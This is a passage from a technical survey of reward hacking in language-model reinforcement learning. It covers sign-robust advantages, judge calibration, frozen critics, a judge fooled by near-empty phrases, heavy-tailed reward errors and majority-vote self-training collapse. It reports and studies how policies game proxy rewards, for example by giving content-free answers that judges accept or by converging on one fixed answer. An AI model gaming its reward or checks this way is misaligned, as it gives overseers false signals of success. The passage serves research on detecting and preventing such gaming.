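| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the critic and optimiser reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with a new KL reference, original reward model | 67.5% |
| Full method, one refit | 68.6% |
| Full method, two refits | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained. The remaining 4.2 points combine the effects of the weights and of retraining the reward model. Exponents from 0.001 to 0.03 gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.4% with no clear trend, which also suggests the exact weights matter little.

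The weights did matter in a toy problem, where they were used at full strength. In this problem, the policy picks a point in a square and the reward model is a network with only four hidden units. Under ordinary PPO, the reward model's agreement with the true reward fell quickly as the policy moved, and the true reward dropped after an early gain. With repeated refits, the policy came close to the best possible reward. The toy problem therefore supports the theory, while the language-model results mainly support letting the policy move in stages.

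### How easily an answer's advantage changes sign

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, change how much each answer contributes to the policy update without changing the reward model. They start from the sign of the advantage, because if a bad answer gets a positive advantage by mistake, the update makes that answer more likely.

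Their method, SignCert-PO, estimates how fragile each sign is. A typical reward model turns an answer into a list of numbers $h$, its features, and computes the score as $w \cdot h + b$. They use a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, so the advantage of answer $j$ is

$$A_j = w \cdot (h_j - \bar h),$$

where $\bar h$ is the average of the features over the group. Changing the weights $w$ by a vector $v$ changes the advantage by $v \cdot (h_j - \bar h)$, which is at most $\|v\|\,\|h_j - \bar h\|$ in size. The sign is therefore safe as long as $\|v\|$ stays below

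$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j - \bar h\|}.$$

This is the *certified sign-preservation radius*. A high score does not guarantee a large radius, because an answer with unusual features can have a large advantage that a small change in $w$ would reverse.

The method then replaces each advantage with the least favourable value that a change of size $\epsilon$ could produce, which is $A_j(1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j)$. For a group of four answers and $\epsilon = 0.3$, the numbers might be:

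| Answer | Advantage | Distance from average features | Radius | Multiplier | Advantage used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 8 | 0.25 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | −1.8 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.5 | −0.9 |
| 4 | −1.2 | 6 | 0.20 | −0.5 | 0.6 |

The answer with the highest score now becomes less likely. Ono and colleagues let the multiplier go below zero, so training pushes an answer whose radius is below $\epsilon$ in the opposite direction. They choose $\epsilon$ separately for each batch so that a fixed share of answers falls below it, 40% in one experiment. The method would therefore reverse the updates for that share of answers even if the reward model were perfect.

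The radius measures how sensitive the reward model's judgment is, and a stable judgment can still be wrong. If a reward model consistently favours a confident tone, confident answers may have a large radius. The guarantee also covers only changes to $w$, the last layer. Still, answers with a larger radius kept their sign more often when the whole reward model was perturbed (rank correlation 0.72), and their signs matched the gold model's more often.

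The paper also tracks the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own answers as the policy drifts. In ordinary training on the summarisation task, accuracy fell towards 50%, which is chance level, while the proxy reward kept rising and the share of advantages with the wrong sign grew. With SignCert-PO, accuracy stayed around 60% and was higher than in ordinary training at every KL divergence, so the method did more than slow the drift.

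A 1-billion-parameter model reached a final win rate of 60.0% on this task with SignCert-PO and 21.0% without it. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak, near 100 nats, would still have given a lower true reward than SignCert-PO reached. In one chatbot experiment, ordinary training reduced the win rate from 37.8% to 26.9%, while SignCert-PO raised it to 48.6%. SignCert-PO had the best result in five of six settings. In the sixth, it reached 66.0%, compared with 66.9% for ordinary training and 78.3% for a competing method. The authors used the gold model to choose every method's settings, which a developer without the true reward could not do.

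SignCert-PO moved the edge of the validity region but did not remove it. When the KL penalty weight was cut from 0.01 to 0.001, the true reward collapsed with or without the method.

### Ranking and calibration

A reward model can rank answers correctly and still give them misleading scores. When each answer is either right or wrong, researchers measure *ranking* by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. *Calibration* means that the scores match frequencies, so that 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are right. Squaring every score leaves the ranking unchanged but can ruin the calibration, because answers that scored 0.8 now score 0.64 even though 80% of them are still right.

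The training method determines which kind of accuracy loss matters. Under GRPO, adding the same amount to every score has no effect. But if the reward is 1 for scores above a fixed cut-off and 0 otherwise, the same addition can cause many wrong answers to be rewarded.

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, measured both properties during training. Without seeing the answer key, their judge, a 27-billion-parameter model built by their own company, estimates the probability that a final answer is correct. They calibrated it once on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models and then froze it. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy against it for 100 steps on mathematics problems. An answer checker recorded whether each of the 25,600 samples was correct but did not influence the training.

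The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout. The AUC was 0.956, and the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies was 0.074. Accuracy on a standard test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% when the answer key was used as the reward and 72.8% with random rewards. The study used one seed and one subject, with a judge far larger than the policy.

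The judge's calibration failed on a new set of 1,758 problems that the policy mostly got wrong. Its average probability was 0.28, although only 17% of the answers were right. Its ranking of answers held up much better, with an AUC of 0.89. A change in the share of right answers could produce this pattern. In the calibration data, 36% were right. If right and wrong answers keep their usual scores but only 17% are right, an answer scored 0.5 is right only about 27% of the time. A new set of problems can cause this shift even if the policy hasn't changed. The policy still improved to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% when trained with the answer key on the same problems, a difference within the noise.

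In *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), ranking and calibration diverged during training. Li and colleagues took the critic from an ordinary PPO run on mathematics, where it had learned from 563,200 checked answers to predict whether an answer would be correct. They froze it and used it as the reward for a 4-billion-parameter policy. In the main runs, they corrected its score for length and gave a reward of 1 above a cut-off and 0 below. They made only one update per batch, so every importance ratio was 1 and any failure had to come from the proxy reward.

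The main runs lasted 310 to 378 steps. The authors tested two of them for drift and found no significant trend in the AUC, but the cut-off became too lenient. The share of answers rewarded exceeded the share that were right by at most one percentage point at the start and by about five points by step 300. The critic still ranked the answers well, but more wrong ones now scored above the cut-off. Refitting the cut-off on freshly checked answers could correct this error, but not a decline in the critic's ability to rank answers.

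The critic's ranking accuracy declined significantly in only one run, which used the length-corrected score directly as the reward, without a cut-off. The policy exploited the score's remaining dependence on length by writing longer and longer answers. Between steps 80 and 250, the share of answers that finished within the 5,120-token limit fell from 0.36 to 0.02, and the AUC fell from 0.968 to 0.932. The critic's parameters had not changed, but it was now scoring a kind of text that was rare in its training data.

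Accuracy on a set of 30 competition problems had fallen to 16.2%, below the policy's starting accuracy of 21.2%, while the AUC was still high at 0.932. The AUC can stay high because it pools answers to different problems, so a critic can score well just by separating easy problems from hard ones. When Li and colleagues scored only the first 256 tokens of each answer, the pooled AUC was 0.958, but the AUC among answers to the same problem was 0.526, close to chance. Training depends on comparing answers to the same problem, so a small fall in the pooled AUC may hide a larger loss of accuracy in those comparisons.

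The gap between reward and actual accuracy gave no warning in this run either. The critic's average score stayed within 0.075 of the training accuracy for all 257 steps, a margin similar to the one Agnihotri and Kapoor report for their healthy run. Accuracy on the training samples hardly fell, so the critic's scores for those answers were roughly right while the policy got worse on new problems. The clearest sign was repetition in the answers, which stated their result an average of 1.8 times at the start and 68 times at step 250.

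### Why a short stable run can mislead

The failing run looked successful at first. Its accuracy on the competition problems peaked at 29.2%, above the 25.0% peak of a run trained on checked answers, and its results were best around step 110. If it had ended at step 100, the authors would have seen rising accuracy, a small gap between reward and truth, and a high AUC. The judge experiment ended at step 100, so its flat gap covers only the policies it had reached by then. It used different models and a learning rate twice as high, so the two step counts are not directly comparable. Both papers plot their measurements against training steps instead of KL, so it is hard to say how far the policy drifted while each scorer remained accurate.

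A trend can also look flat because there is too little data to detect a decline. In one of the main runs with the frozen critic, the AUC changed by −0.006 per 100 steps, with a $t$ statistic of −0.79. That implies a standard error of about 0.0076, so the true rate could plausibly be as low as −0.02. In the run that failed, the AUC fell by 0.010 per 100 steps, so the test could not rule out a decline twice as fast as that.

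The stable runs also may not have optimized the reward very strongly. With a cut-off, a policy gains nothing by raising a score already above it. Over 300 steps, the main runs raised the share of correct answers on training problems only from about 52% to 53–54%, while training on checked answers raised it from 52.2% to 55.8%.

A policy can also start outside the validity region. Li and colleagues ran the same kind of training with answers limited to 1,024 tokens, so only 0.7% of them finished. From the first step, the critic's average score was about 0.4 above the true accuracy. Accuracy on the training problems rose from 5.5% to 19.3%, while accuracy on held-out problems with a normal limit fell from 49.1% to 39.1%. A simpler check, in which the critic scored existing long answers cut down to 1,024 tokens, would have missed the problem. In that check, 88% of the answers that the critic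 scored above the threshold had been correct before they were cut. When the policy wrote under the limit, the share was 21%.

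## A judge model that rewarded near-empty answers

The frozen critic became less accurate over hundreds of steps, but a scorer can also have a serious flaw from the start that does no harm until the policy learns to exploit it. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that ended this way. The policy stopped solving problems and answered almost every question with only a short phrase of the kind that introduces a solution. The judge model marked about 90% of these answers correct.

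### The run

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B and the judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The judge received the question, the policy's answer and a correct reference answer, and decided only whether the two answers matched. The reward was 1 if the judge said they matched and 0 otherwise. Training made one pass over 30,000 questions, and the policy wrote four answers to each, or 120,000 in all. The algorithm was REINFORCE, a simple method that, like GRPO, has no critic. The KL penalty had a weight of 0.01.

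During training, the answers shrank abruptly to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence surged. Both measures looked very different in a run that did not collapse. When Zhao and colleagues gave the collapsed policy 5,000 other questions, 94% of its answers were the same phrase, and the rest were similar. An answer without a result can't match the reference answer, so the true reward was practically zero while the proxy reward was about 0.9. Anyone watching only the reward would have thought the run was a success, although the length and KL curves both showed a problem.

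### Good judges with the same flaw

To see how common the flaw was, Zhao and colleagues gave other judges ten answers with no content, including punctuation marks and introductory phrases in several languages. They used questions from five test sets and measured the false-positive rate, the share of questions on which the judge accepted the empty answer. They also measured how well most of the judges agreed with human graders on 500 ordinary answers, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

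| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for any phrase and test set | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | not reported |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | not reported |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones, but the difference between the two kinds of test should still concern anyone choosing a judge. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, but it accepted empty answers more than four times as often. The agreement test used a model's attempts to solve the problems, so it contained almost nothing like the answers the policy later learned to give.

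Even when the judge's false-positive rate is well below 90%, a policy can get more reward by always giving the same empty answer. This happens when the judge accepts that answer more often than it accepts the policy's real attempts. On a set of hard competition problems, GPT-4o accepted one of the phrases 15% of the time, so a policy that solved only 10% of those problems would get more reward by always answering with that phrase.

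Within the Qwen2.5 family, the judges with 32 and 72 billion parameters accepted more empty answers than those with 7 and 14 billion, which combined low false-positive rates with good agreement. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the problem themselves and compare their own result, instead of the submitted answer, with the reference. Hiding the question from the judge gave this explanation some support. The 72-billion judge's average false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder mathematics. It fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions, where a judge often needs the question to tell whether two answers are equivalent.

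Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts was unreliable. It lowered the 72-billion-parameter judge's average rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

### The repaired reward model

To fix the flaw, Zhao and colleagues trained a judge on examples of it. They started with an existing set of 160,000 graded answers. They had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 of the questions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these sentences as wrong. None of the ten test phrases was among them. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the combined data produced a judge with an average false-positive rate of 0.1% and a highest rate of 2.9%. Its agreement with people was 0.90, so it had not just learned to reject everything. A 32-billion-parameter version had an average false-positive rate of 0.8%.

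Most of the improvement may have come from the original 160,000 examples. An earlier judge, built from the same 7-billion-parameter model on those examples alone, already had an average rate of 1.1%. The added fragments mainly helped in the worst case, where they lowered the rate from 11.5% to 2.9%.

These tests used a fixed list of phrases, but a policy in training can find new ones. A small search suggests there are many. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million short texts for ones similar in meaning to three of the known phrases and tried six of the matches on GPT-4o. On average, GPT-4o accepted them on 5% to 26% of questions, depending on the test set. The repaired judges rarely accepted unseen phrases, which is encouraging, but training a new policy against those judges would be a stronger test.

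### Why one isolated flaw gives an abrupt failure

In the experiments with a known true reward, the policy moved gradually towards answers that the proxy overrated. An isolated flaw produces a different pattern, which follows from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the standard derivation. The probabilities of all answers to a prompt must sum to 1. Setting the derivative of the penalised objective with respect to each $\pi(y)$ equal to a common constant gives $\ln\pi(y) = \ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + r(y)/\beta + \text{constant}$, so

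$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose one flawed answer has reference probability $q = 10^{-6}$ and a proxy reward 1 higher than every ordinary answer. Then the odds of the flawed answer against all the others are almost exactly $q\,e^{1/\beta}$.

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Odds of the flawed answer | Its share of answers | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
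| 0.10 | 0.022 | 2.2% | 0.19 |
| 0.08 | 0.27 | 21% | 2.4 |
| 0.0724 | 1.0 | 50% | 6.2 |
| 0.06 | 17 | 95% | 12.8 |
| 0.05 | 485 | 99.8% | 13.8 |

Halving the penalty takes the best policy from almost entirely sound to almost entirely broken. The balance tips at $\beta = 1/\ln(1/q)$.

The same failure is steady when measured against KL, with each extra nat adding roughly 6 to 10 percentage points to the flawed answer's probability. But moving all probability to the flawed answer takes only $\ln(1/q)$, or 13.8 nats. In the earlier worked example of gradual overoptimization, the true reward did not peak until 20 nats, so a KL limit chosen from that curve would allow a complete collapse here.

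The penalty in the judge run was much too weak to prevent this. With $\beta = 0.01$, if a flaw that originally appeared in one answer in a million comes to appear in every answer, the penalty is only 0.14, so the change is favoured whenever it raises the reward by more than that. The run also normalised its rewards, which changes the size of the gain, but the gain would have to shrink a great deal to fall below 0.14.

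A stronger penalty would block this flaw, but it would also restrict useful changes, because the penalty depends on how rare an answer is under the reference, not on whether it is good. At $\beta = 0.1$, a correct answer with a reference probability of 1% and the same advantage of 1 reaches odds of about 220 to 1, while the flaw stays at 2%. But on a harder problem, the correct answer might have a reference probability of only $10^{-7}$. Any penalty weak enough to let that answer dominate the other ordinary answers would already fail to block the flaw. *ARMOR* (2026) tested the extreme setting $\beta = 1$ and describes the result as a uniform penalty on all deviations.

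### When correct answers earn the same reward

The calculation assumes that answers exploiting the flaw earn more than every ordinary answer, but in the judge run, correct answers also earned 1. The formula multiplies the probabilities of answers with equal rewards by the same factor, so their ratio is the same as under the reference. If the reference solves a problem 30% of the time and gives the empty answer one time in a million, the ideal penalised policy is still 300,000 times more likely to give a correct answer than the empty one.

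The actual policy ended up giving the empty answer anyway, probably because a 7-billion-parameter model can't learn to pick the right answer to every question, as the ideal policy does. Giving the same phrase for every question is easy to learn and earned a reward about 90% of the time.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly shows that training can reach a harmful policy even when the penalised optimum is harmless. Its toy policies choose each token based only on the previous one and earn a reward for any valid output. Training from each of eight random starting models made almost every output valid but removed nearly all variety. The trained policies were further from the target distribution than other policies of the same kind.

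### The wait before the first sample

Training can't reinforce an answer that the policy never produces. At $q = 10^{-6}$, the first flawed answer takes a million draws on average, and 120,000 answers from the reference policy would have only an 11% chance of including one. Flawed answers in the judge run therefore probably either started out more common than one in a million or became more common as training changed the policy.

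The form of the exploited answers makes this plausible. Many ordinary solutions begin with the same kind of phrase, so the policy only had to learn to stop after it. If the reference began one answer in ten that way and stopped there one time in 10,000, then $q$ would be $10^{-5}$, and 120,000 draws would contain 1.2 such answers on average. Reinforcing the early stop on one question would probably make it more likely on others. Once a flawed answer appears, an update can favour it strongly. Under GRPO, for example, the only rewarded answer in a group of 16 has an advantage of $\sqrt{15} \approx 3.9$.

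Even after training has begun to favour the flaw, the average reward may hardly move for a while. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models the KL penalty as a pull on the log-odds $\ell$ of bad answers, with strength $\beta(\ell - \ell_{\text{ref}})$. Suppose that a reward advantage $g$ pushes the other way at a constant rate:

$$\frac{d\ell}{dt} = g - \beta(\ell - \ell_{\text{ref}}).$$

The log-odds settle at $\ell_{\text{ref}} + g/\beta$, which agrees with the formula for the best policy. With $g = 1$, $\beta = 0.01$ and $q = 10^{-6}$, the flawed answer takes 9.7 units of time to reach a 1% share and another 10.7 to reach 99%. For almost half of that time, the flaw adds less than 0.01 to the average reward. The log-odds change smoothly, but the failure looks sudden because nearly all of the change in probability happens in the second half. In real training, the model must also sample the flawed answer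 for the first time before its share can grow, which makes the onset harder to predict. Researchers study this delay by deliberately planting flaws.

The same rarity makes the flaw hard to find beforehand. A best-of-1,000 test on one prompt has a 0.1% chance of including it. Testing 1,000 prompts raises the chance to 63%, but if the flaw appeared, it would typically affect one or two prompts and hardly change the average.

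### Heavy-tailed reward errors

With an advantage of 1, the policy has to give the flawed answer often to gain much. If some errors are enormous, the policy can gain just as much by making them rarely, and then it needs almost no KL. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this is possible when the errors are *heavy-tailed*. A reward $U$ has a heavy tail if the probability of very high values shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that

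$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(U > x) = \infty \quad\text{for every } t > 0.$$

If the proxy reward of the reference policy's answers is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target $M$ and any $\epsilon > 0$, there is a policy with an average proxy reward above $M$ and a KL divergence from the reference below $\epsilon$. The theorem also requires that the reward depend only on the finished text and that each chosen token be added to the text so far. Ordinary language-model training meets both conditions.

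The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a high threshold $t$ and raise the total probability of answers that score above it to $c/t$, leaving the proportions within each group unchanged. Each of these answers scores more than $t$, so together they add about $c$ or more to the average. The KL is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{P(U>t)}.$$

For a heavy tail, $\ln(1/P(U>t))$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the KL goes to zero as the threshold rises.

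For example, suppose $P(U > x) = x^{-3}$ for $x \ge 1$, so the average reward under the reference is 1.5. The table below gives the results for $c = 10$. The last column shows the largest possible gain at the same KL if the reward were normally distributed with the same standard deviation.

| Threshold | Probability of exceeding it, before | After | KL (nats) | Gain in average reward | Largest gain with a normal tail |
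|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^3$ | $10^{-9}$ | $10^{-2}$ | 0.15 | 15 | 0.48 |
| $10^5$ | $10^{-15}$ | $10^{-4}$ | 0.0024 | 15 | 0.060 |
| $10^7$ | $10^{-21}$ | $10^{-6}$ | 0.000034 | 15 | 0.0071 |

The last policy differs from the reference in only one answer in a million, yet its average proxy reward is eleven times as high. If the true reward has a light tail, a KL this small also means that the true reward barely changes. The apparent gain is then false, but the policy is hardly worse than before. A KL monitor would not detect this problem, unlike in the judge run, where the true reward collapsed and the KL surged.

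Changing $\beta$ does not remove the problem. If the reward has a heavy tail, the sum that normalises $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ is infinite for every $\beta$, so the penalised objective has no maximum. But the theorem only shows that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase the reward and the KL together, which might still improve the true reward.

A model with a limited answer length also has finitely many possible answers, so its reward distribution can resemble a heavy tail only over some range. A bounded reward, such as a judge's score of 0 or 1, rules out the heavy-tail effect. The judge run used such a reward and still collapsed, so bounding the reward protects against enormous errors but not against a common answer that the judge wrongly accepts.

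### Light tails and real reward models

Light-tailed errors are harmless if they are also independent of the true reward. Let the proxy be $V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error. The factor $e^{(V+X)/\beta}$ is the product of $e^{V/\beta}$ and $e^{X/\beta}$, so $V$ has the same distribution as if the policy had optimised it directly. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the true reward grows without limit as $\beta$ goes to zero, provided $V$ has no upper bound. This result requires tails thin enough for the best policy to exist at every $\beta$. Normal tails are thin enough, but exponential tails are not, even though they also count as light.

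Independence is a strong assumption, and it is not enough to assume instead that errors average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which $V$ is standard normal. The error is normal with standard deviation 2 when $V$ lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The highest proxy scores then come almost entirely from answers of middling quality, so the average true reward of the selected answers stays bounded however strict the selection. Its limit is 1, not the 0 given in the paper, because the better of the middling answers are more likely to pass a high threshold. Kwa and colleagues favor this kind of dependence as the explanation for the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured.

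They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except for Starling's scores on random sequences, which were ambiguous. But 16,000 samples would have only a 1.6% chance of including a flaw that occurs once in a million samples, so a light-tailed sample doesn't rule out the kind of failure seen in the judge run.

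A direct search for high-scoring text found strings that Llama was extremely unlikely to write. The best one had a log-probability of about −1,340. Using this string in 1% of answers would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence from the reference policy and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. With nearly the same divergence, a policy could always give a flawed answer that the reference policy writes one time in a million. An adversarial string is therefore dangerous in training only if the reference policy has a realistic chance of writing it. The reference policy is far more likely to write introductory phrases than the strings this search found.

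### How far the best policy can jump

The judge in the collapsed run stayed the same throughout, but developers do revise judges between runs. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) studies how much the best policy can change when the reward changes slightly. Without a penalty, the best policy can change completely. If two answers tie for the highest reward, any increase for one makes it the only best answer, so a policy that always gave the other must switch to it. A policy that divided its answers evenly among $m$ tied options must move by $(m-1)/m$ in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of answers.

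The highest achievable reward barely changes in the process. The policy jumps between answers with almost equal proxy rewards, but their true quality can differ greatly. A yes-or-no judge creates many such ties, since a correct answer and a wrongly accepted empty one both earn exactly 1. Xu also proves that the best policy changes continuously if each choice has a single best option and still does under all nearby rewards.

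A penalty removes the jump. Xu's proof covers a bonus for entropy, a measure of how widely a policy spreads its probability. A KL penalty differs from such a bonus only by a term in $\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}$, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows, and this term does not change when the reward does. Xu's bound therefore carries over. If no reward changes by more than $\delta$, the best policy moves by at most

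$$\frac{\delta}{2\beta(1-\gamma)}$$

in total variation, where $\gamma$ is the discount applied to later rewards. The objectives used for language models generally have no discounting, and the bound is infinite at $\gamma = 1$. Treating the whole answer as a single action avoids this and gives $\delta/2\beta$.

The bound still allows steep changes. At $\beta = 0.01$, it reaches 1, the largest possible distance, when $\delta$ is 0.02. In the earlier example, the odds of the flawed answer depend on its advantage divided by $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.01$, raising the advantage from 0.1 to 0.2 therefore increases the flawed answer's share from 2% to 99.8%. Revising a judge can change its scores by that much. Removing the question from the prompt changed Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate on school arithmetic by 88 points.

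Under a KL penalty there is exactly one best policy, and it gives every answer some probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes from this that the policy cannot collapse onto a few answers. This is true in the strict sense that no probability reaches zero. But at $\beta = 0.05$ all the ordinary answers in the example have a combined probability of 0.2%, which a user would call a collapse.

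Xu's results compare the best policies for two different rewards, so they can't explain why a run with a fixed judge fails partway through or show how quickly training would respond to a change in the reward. If a developer repairs the judge after a collapse, the best policy immediately returns to sound answers, but the trained policy may be unable to. At $\beta = 0.01$ and an advantage of 1, the fully collapsed policy gives all ordinary answers together a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-38}$. Sampling would never produce one for the repaired judge to reward, so the developer would have to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

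## Training on the model's own majority vote

A *majority-vote reward* treats the policy's most frequent answer as correct, so it changes as the policy changes, unlike the fixed scorer in the judge run. It needs no labels, so developers can use it when labels are expensive or nobody knows the solution. The most frequent of many sampled answers can replace the correct answer because it is usually right more often than a single sample.

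### How the reward works

The policy writes several answers to a problem, and a program extracts the final result of each. The most frequent result becomes the label. Answers that give this result receive a reward of 1 and the others receive 0, and then training continues as usual. Suppose the correct result is 15 and a group of eight answers looks like this:

| Final result | Number of answers | Majority-vote reward | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage with the true label |
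|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 1 | 1.29 | −0.58 |
| 15 (correct) | 2 | 0 | −0.77 | 1.73 |
| 9, 20 and 31 | 1 each | 0 | −0.77 | −0.58 |

The majority vote is wrong here, so the update favours 12 over 15. The three remaining answers get a negative advantage whether the label is 12 or 15, so the feedback is still partly correct. When the vote is right, it gives the same rewards as the correct label.

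The average reward depends only on how much the answers to each problem agree. A policy that solves every problem earns 1, but so does one that answers 12 to every problem, which is much easier to learn. The judge run had a similar tie, but the judge accepted the empty phrase from the start, whereas a majority vote penalises a rare answer until it becomes the most frequent one for some problem. Once all the answers agree, every advantage is zero, so the reward can't correct the policy even if every answer is wrong.

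### Rise and collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with this reward. Each update used 32 answers to each of 16 problems, with a KL penalty weight of 0.001. They ran the method on three sets of mathematics problems: 12,000 from the MATH dataset, 919 from past AIME competitions, and 17,398 from DAPO, a harder collection. They measured accuracy on three other sets of competition problems.

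Peak accuracy was about twice the base model's for every training set. With MATH and AIME, the peak matched that of training on true labels. With DAPO, accuracy at first rose as fast as with true labels, peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, and then collapsed. The best accuracy with DAPO was about 75% of what training on true labels eventually reached.

The proxy reward and the KL divergence both jumped as test accuracy fell. By step 1,200 the policy gave 1 as the final result for every problem, surrounded by incoherent text. The vote counts only the final result, so the reward did not depend on whether the rest of the answer was intelligible.

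One pass through DAPO takes about 1,090 steps, so the decline began around the middle of the first pass and repeated problems can't explain it. A MATH run also collapsed, but only after more than two passes, or 1,500 steps. The AIME run lasted ten passes, but only about 570 steps, so it may have ended too early to collapse. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that harder problems bring collapse sooner because agreeing on an answer becomes much easier than finding the right one. A 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO but stayed stable on MATH.

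### Other rewards based on the model's confidence

Majority voting is one of several rewards that use a model's confidence as evidence of correctness. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared five of these rewards. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with each one, using 64 problems per step, eight answers per problem and no KL penalty.

| What the reward measures | What happened |
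|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority | Gradual decline, without collapse in the first pass |
| Self-certainty: distance of the next-token probabilities from uniform | Gradual decline, without collapse in the first pass |
| Probability of the whole answer | Answers became very short |
| Average log-probability of the chosen tokens | Answers became repetitive |
| Low average entropy of the next-token probabilities | Answers became repetitive |

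The probability of an answer is a product of numbers below one, so short answers score higher. Averaging over tokens removes that advantage, but then repetitive answers score higher, because repeated text is easy to predict.

He and colleagues also varied the training settings and found that nearly all of them affected only the timing of the decline. A KL penalty with weight 0.005 delayed the collapse of majority-vote training by only about 40 steps. Their most stable combination of settings lasted about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes.

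Taking more samples per problem made collapse come sooner, although it makes the vote more reliable. With 32 answers per problem, training collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 it collapsed within 220. With eight or fewer, it stayed stable for the whole pass of about 270 steps. He and colleagues think this is because a larger sample strengthens the majority signal. Another possible reason is that a group contributes to the update only if its answers disagree. If one answer in 20 differs from the majority, a group of eight is unanimous 66% of the time, but a group of 32 only 19% of the time, so larger groups update the model on more problems.

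Splitting each batch into 64 separate updates caused collapse within 20 steps. He et al. attribute this to rewards that no longer match the policy as it changes. But 20 of these steps contain 1,280 updates, and the most stable runs collapsed after about 1,000 updates, so the number of updates might explain much of the difference in how many steps the runs lasted.

Self-certainty training was unusually stable. It did not collapse with any number of samples per problem, but it also improved little. For a vocabulary $V$, the reward at each token is

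$$\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,\pi) = -\ln|V| - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V}\ln\pi(v),$$

where $U$ gives every token the same probability. The sum counts every token in the vocabulary equally, so it mostly reflects how firmly the model rules out tokens it would hardly ever choose. For example, with four tokens, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 score 2.08. Probabilities of 0.70, 0.2999, 0.00005 and 0.00005 score 3.96, although the model is less sure what to write next. He and colleagues point out that an improbable answer can therefore score as well as a probable one. This weak link to the policy's preferences would explain both the stability and the small gains.

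In *Co-rewarding*, however, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) saw self-certainty training collapse on both MATH and DAPO problems. Their learning rate was three times that of He and colleagues, and the models they trained on MATH included Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which He and colleagues also used.

### What the proposed indicator can predict

He and colleagues propose the *Model Collapse Step* as an indicator of how much a model would gain from ordinary training with true labels. It is the training step at which the majority vote and the true label give the same reward to fewer than 1% of answers. Across seven models, those that collapsed later under majority-vote training also gained more from true labels. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, the step ranged from 14 to 195, and the researchers estimate that finding it this way takes 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training.

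This helps a developer choose between models, but it can't give early warning of collapse during a run, because by the time fewer than 1% of the rewards are right, nearly every answer agrees with a wrong majority. The indicator's definition also compares each reward with the true one, although the paper says that the indicator needs no true labels.

Entropy does not reliably signal collapse either. It fell faster in He and colleagues' majority-vote run than in training on true labels, but it was high after collapse in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment because the policy wrote nearly random text before its fixed answer.

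### How wrong votes can still help

He and colleagues explain the rise and fall as *sharpening*, in which training makes each problem's most frequent answer more frequent. Their theorem assumes that the majority answer to each problem never changes. But under that assumption, the policy's final accuracy would equal the accuracy of its initial majority votes, which is normally higher than its starting accuracy. A policy can end up answering 1 to every problem only if the majority answer changes on most of them, so training on some problems must change the answers to others.

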